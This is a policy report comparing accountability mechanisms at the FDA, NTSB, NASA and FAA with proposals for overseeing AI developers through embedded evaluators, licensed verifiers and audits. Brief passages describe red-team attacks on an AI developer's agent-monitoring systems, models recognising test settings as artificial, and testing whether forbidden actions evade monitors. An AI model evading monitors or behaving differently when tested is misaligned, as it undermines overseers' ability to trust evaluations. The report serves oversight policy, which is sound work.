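The November 2022 figures leave out eight votes that a later vote replaced.

In the first year, the FDA followed favourable and unfavourable votes about equally often. The rates diverged later because it approved more drugs from both groups, which raised its agreement with favourable votes and lowered its agreement with unfavourable ones. The median time to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence may have emerged in those two years, so many of the later approvals were probably not overrides. In six cases, the committee voted against a drug and then for it at a second meeting. But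 when the FDA approved a drug after an unfavourable vote, it usually did so without asking the committee again. The committees wanted to wait for trial results on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results came in, clearly overriding its advisers.

By late 2022, 97% of drugs had won approval after a favourable vote from an FDA advisory committee, compared with 33% after an unfavourable one. This doesn't prove that the votes caused the decisions, because the FDA's own reviewers study the same trials and might have reached the same conclusions on their own. Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the FDA sets up committees in a way that favours the decision it wants.

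A second study gives little support to the suspicion that the FDA chooses temporary committee members for their views. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the FDA followed 75 of 88 advisory committee recommendations (85%) within a year. Half the voters were temporary members who joined for a particular meeting. If the FDA were choosing them for their views, their votes should match its decisions much better than permanent members' votes do. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's action in 77 cases and the permanent members' in 71, a difference that could easily be chance.

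The FDA has been slower to act on warnings about drugs already on sale. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covers votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA disagreed with its advisory committees after 13 of 27 meetings on safety measures such as new warnings or withdrawals, according to remarks by the researcher Audrey Zhang reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In 12 of the 13 cases, the FDA did not take the recommended measure within a year. Daval and colleagues found agreement in 23 of 26 such cases, but followed most of them for much longer. Both results could be right if the FDA often acts on these warnings after more than a year.

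### When the agency does not ask

A committee can influence only the decisions that the FDA brings to it. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell further, from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to earlier research that Daval and colleagues cite. The literature review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the decline in meetings as a sign that the FDA is strategic about when to seek outside advice.

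According to the investment bank Jefferies, the FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings in 2025 and went against the committee after three of them (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024 (BioSpace, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). One different decision would have changed the 2025 rate by 14 percentage points, so the fall in meetings is better evidence of a change than the rise in disagreement. The FDA convened no committee on a drug application for the nine months before 30 April 2026 (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*).

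Committees can also be too lenient. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that an FDA panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides in July 2026 despite little evidence that they were safe or useful. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had wanted that outcome.

### Recommendations after accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, *49 USC 1135* requires the Secretary to give a formal written reply within 90 days. The reply must say whether the Secretary will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must include a timetable for anything adopted and reasons for a refusal.

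The NTSB also keeps a recommendation open until it judges the recipient's action sufficient, so the recipient cannot close it by announcing a fix (NTSB's *Status Explanation*). The NTSB's chair must review open recommendations at least every five years and send Congress a decision, with reasons, on whether to update, close or reissue each one (U.S. Code's *Title 49, §1116*).

In September 2022, a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail's control system unscrew in flight. The NTSB recommended clearer maintenance instructions, and the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, began requiring mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they disassembled the part. De Havilland did this even though the 90-day duty binds only the Secretary. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the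 agency closed the recommendation in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Figures this steady are probably running totals, in which a single bad year would be hard to see. More recent counts are similar. According to its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, the NTSB closed 79 recommendations as acceptable and 20 as unacceptable in 2024, an acceptance rate of 80%. In 2025 it closed 67 as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, a rate of 88%.

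These rates would look worse if they included unfinished cases. In 2019 the NTSB had about 1,200 recommendations open at any time. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, received 1,396 recommendations from 2000 onwards. For nearly a quarter of them, the NTSB either closed the recommendation and judged the FAA's response unacceptable or replaced the recommendation after a later crash. It was also dissatisfied with the FAA's response to about a third of the 187 still open.

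Cost explains some of the refusals. The NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would prevent an accident, but the FAA has to justify expensive rules with a cost-benefit analysis. Since 2016 the NTSB has asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on charter flights and similar services. It has repeated the request five times, prompted by later accidents that killed at least 19 people. Recorders might not have saved them, since recorders are mainly used to reveal unsafe flying before or after a crash.

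The Federal Railroad Administration, by contrast, had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). It and the FAA belong to the same department, and the same Secretary must answer the NTSB's recommendations. A duty to reply evidently does not guarantee action, though the replies leave a dated record of who refused.

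Public attention may help get safety findings answered. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the Transportation Secretary acted immediately on the NTSB's urgent recommendations in March. The NTSB made 50 more when it finished its investigation. Six months later its chair was still pressing for action on those still open (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

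The NTSB's 80% isn't comparable to the 14% response rate that the Belfer Center found for AI developers, because the NTSB records what recipients do after years of correspondence, while the Belfer figure leaves out private fixes. Some of the gap may exist because no one keeps such a record for AI.

### Challenger

NASA's contractors had to confirm that their equipment was ready before each space shuttle flight. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA in a telephone conference that cold could make the boosters' rubber seals fail. The company recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the reasoning. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and sent NASA a signed recommendation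 to launch. Challenger broke apart the next morning, killing its crew of seven.

The presidential commission led by William Rogers reported that year that the officials who made the final decision had not known about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. Thiokol's managers had overridden the warning, and Marshall's managers then did not tell their superiors about the dispute. NASA's procedure required a position from the contractor, and by the end of the evening Thiokol's only official position was its managers'.

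The engineers' evidence was incomplete, since hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm flight. But flight reviews normally required contractors to show that a launch was safe, and that night the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. A rule that dissent must accompany the recommendation would have put their argument before the people with authority to delay the launch.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

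An aircraft manufacturer cannot sell a new model in the United States until the FAA certifies it. The FAA has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays them.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that it had found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result. In 2015, one of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA asked colleagues whether the failure of one sensor could set off the software, but the FAA did not learn of this concern.

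Some information was also not shared within the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that flight-test staff knew Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but that key certification engineers did not. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but the people reviewing it did not know about the hazard.

After the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA nevertheless kept the aircraft flying, relying on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on a repair. A second crash followed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. Congress later gave the FAA more control over which company employees act on its behalf, and barred manufacturers from interfering with their work.

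### Six devices and their AI counterparts

The Belfer Center researchers compared the accountability of AI evaluators with that of oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. The Challenger case supports adding protection for dissent to their list, and the Boeing 737 MAX case supports paying analysts from a source the company does not control.

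| Device | Example in another industry | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right of access | Inspectors can enter nuclear plants, banks and meat factories | Mostly voluntary agreements |
| Duty to respond in writing | Transportation Secretary answers the NTSB within 90 days | No general duty to answer an outside tester |
| Power to withhold approval | FDA for drugs, FAA for aircraft | No US approval before release; the EU can restrict a model, usually afterwards |
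| Follow-up checks | NTSB keeps a recommendation open until satisfied | Developers mostly report on their own fixes |
| Protected dissent | FDA procedure for scientific disputes | Company reporting channels and whistleblower protection in California |
| Secure funding | Congress funds the NTSB | Public money for government institutes; some private evaluators rely on developers |

People who might need a dissent procedure have to know about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* recommends making sure all FDA staff and leaders know the agency's dispute process exists.

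### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work in a developer's offices with access similar to its employees'. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

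METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation at OpenAI that summer was more constrained. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and OpenAI's chief executive made a similar promise. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes terms that would make these promises more useful:

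- Evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. Developers can remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings.
- A named senior employee has to review the findings, and serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body.
- The developer publishes a list of the recommendations it will adopt, with a plan, and reports on its progress.

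These terms would give developers a duty much like the Transportation Secretary's. They would also let evaluators bypass a manager who kept a dispute from superiors, as happened at Marshall. But a developer could end the arrangement unless a law or contract made the terms binding. Stephen Casper worked on both this proposal and the Belfer study, so the two are not independent support for the need for follow-up.

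Since September, Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice, but disputes over publishing findings have already threatened evaluators' independence, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

### Licensed verifiers and California's SB 813

An independent verification organisation is a private body, licensed or approved by a government, that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. California created a framework for them in September 2026 with SB 813. A state agency will designate organisations that can show they have expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

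SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier, so California's qualified verifiers may have no one to inspect unless customers or other laws create demand. Illinois will create demand from 2028, when SB 315 will require annual audits. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five verifiers.

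Even a mandatory audit might change little if the developer's own framework allows a risky release. None of these state laws lets a verifier stop such a release.

### The White House Accord

The Associated Press reported that the White House Accord of September 2026 commits the six companies that signed it to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The White House's deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors is earlier than any in the state laws, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so officials could not use it to penalise a company that missed the deadline.

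The board committee may make little difference at OpenAI, whose board already has a safety committee, or at Anthropic, where the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive Risk Reports. A committee could matter more at companies where no director has had a specific duty to read safety findings. The commitment would resemble the NTSB system only if directors also had to answer the auditor in writing.

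The depth of the audits also matters. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet has the methods for this. If a rule only required companies to hire an auditor, a company could comply with an audit at the lowest level, and the auditor might never see a finding like Boeing's simulator result.

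### Unreliable tests

Drug committees can study trials that measure what a medicine does to patients, but AI testers have to infer what a model will do in the world from its behaviour in artificial settings. The model may recognise these settings as artificial, as GPT-6 Astra often did. Developers also change models frequently. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator tested.

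Drug evidence can also be hard to interpret. At the April 2026 meeting that McKenzie describes, a committee voted 6–3 against a breast cancer drug after some members focused on whether patients lived longer, which the company's trial was not designed to establish. The FDA's votes on imperfect evidence can still be useful because committee members explain their doubts in public.

The case for requiring developers to reply formally to safety findings is strong even while tests are poor, but the case for automatically blocking flagged models is weak. In the worked example used earlier to explain incentives, a test flagged 135 of 1,000 models, and 95 of the flagged models were safe. A rule that blocked every flagged model would stop all 95 safe ones. A duty to respond would require 135 written answers, and a developer with good reason to doubt a result could say so.

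Some safety questions are easier to test than how a model will behave in the future. For example, an evaluator embedded in a company can try to get a forbidden action past the company's monitoring software and see whether anyone receives an alert.

### Dependence on developers

Evaluators rely on developers for access and sometimes for pay, so an evaluator who is too critical may not get another contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that embedding evaluators could make this worse by leaving developers to set the terms of assessments. The Boeing employees who checked the MAX had the access they needed to find its faults, but they depended on Boeing for their pay.

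Evaluators kept at a distance from developers would know less than those employees did, so it is better to deal with pay and access separately. A common fund could pay evaluators, and someone other than the developer could choose them. The drug industry already helps pay for the FDA's reviews through fees set under federal law, and a company cannot take its application to a friendlier agency. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects US accounting firms. These measures reduce evaluators' dependence on the industry but do not remove it, since an industry can lobby over the fees and rules.

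### Delay and large firms

Formal approval could hold up useful products. OpenAI began releasing Astra 56 days after the public launch of GPT-5.6. The FDA's median time from a favourable vote to approval is longer than that, at 74 days, and the vote comes only after months of review. A slow process might also keep safer models off the market along with dangerous ones. Unlike large companies, start-ups may not be able to afford specialist staff to deal with auditors and regulators.

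Lawmakers can limit the delay with a deadline, as the American AI Security Act would. They can also exempt companies with lower revenue, as California's SB 53 does for its main duties. But an exempt company could still release a dangerous open-weight model.

A duty to answer findings is much less burdensome than an approval system because a developer can launch before it replies. But a reply that arrives 90 days after a finding would come too late to affect most AI launches. To influence the release, a rule would need to set a shorter deadline or require developers to answer serious findings before launch.
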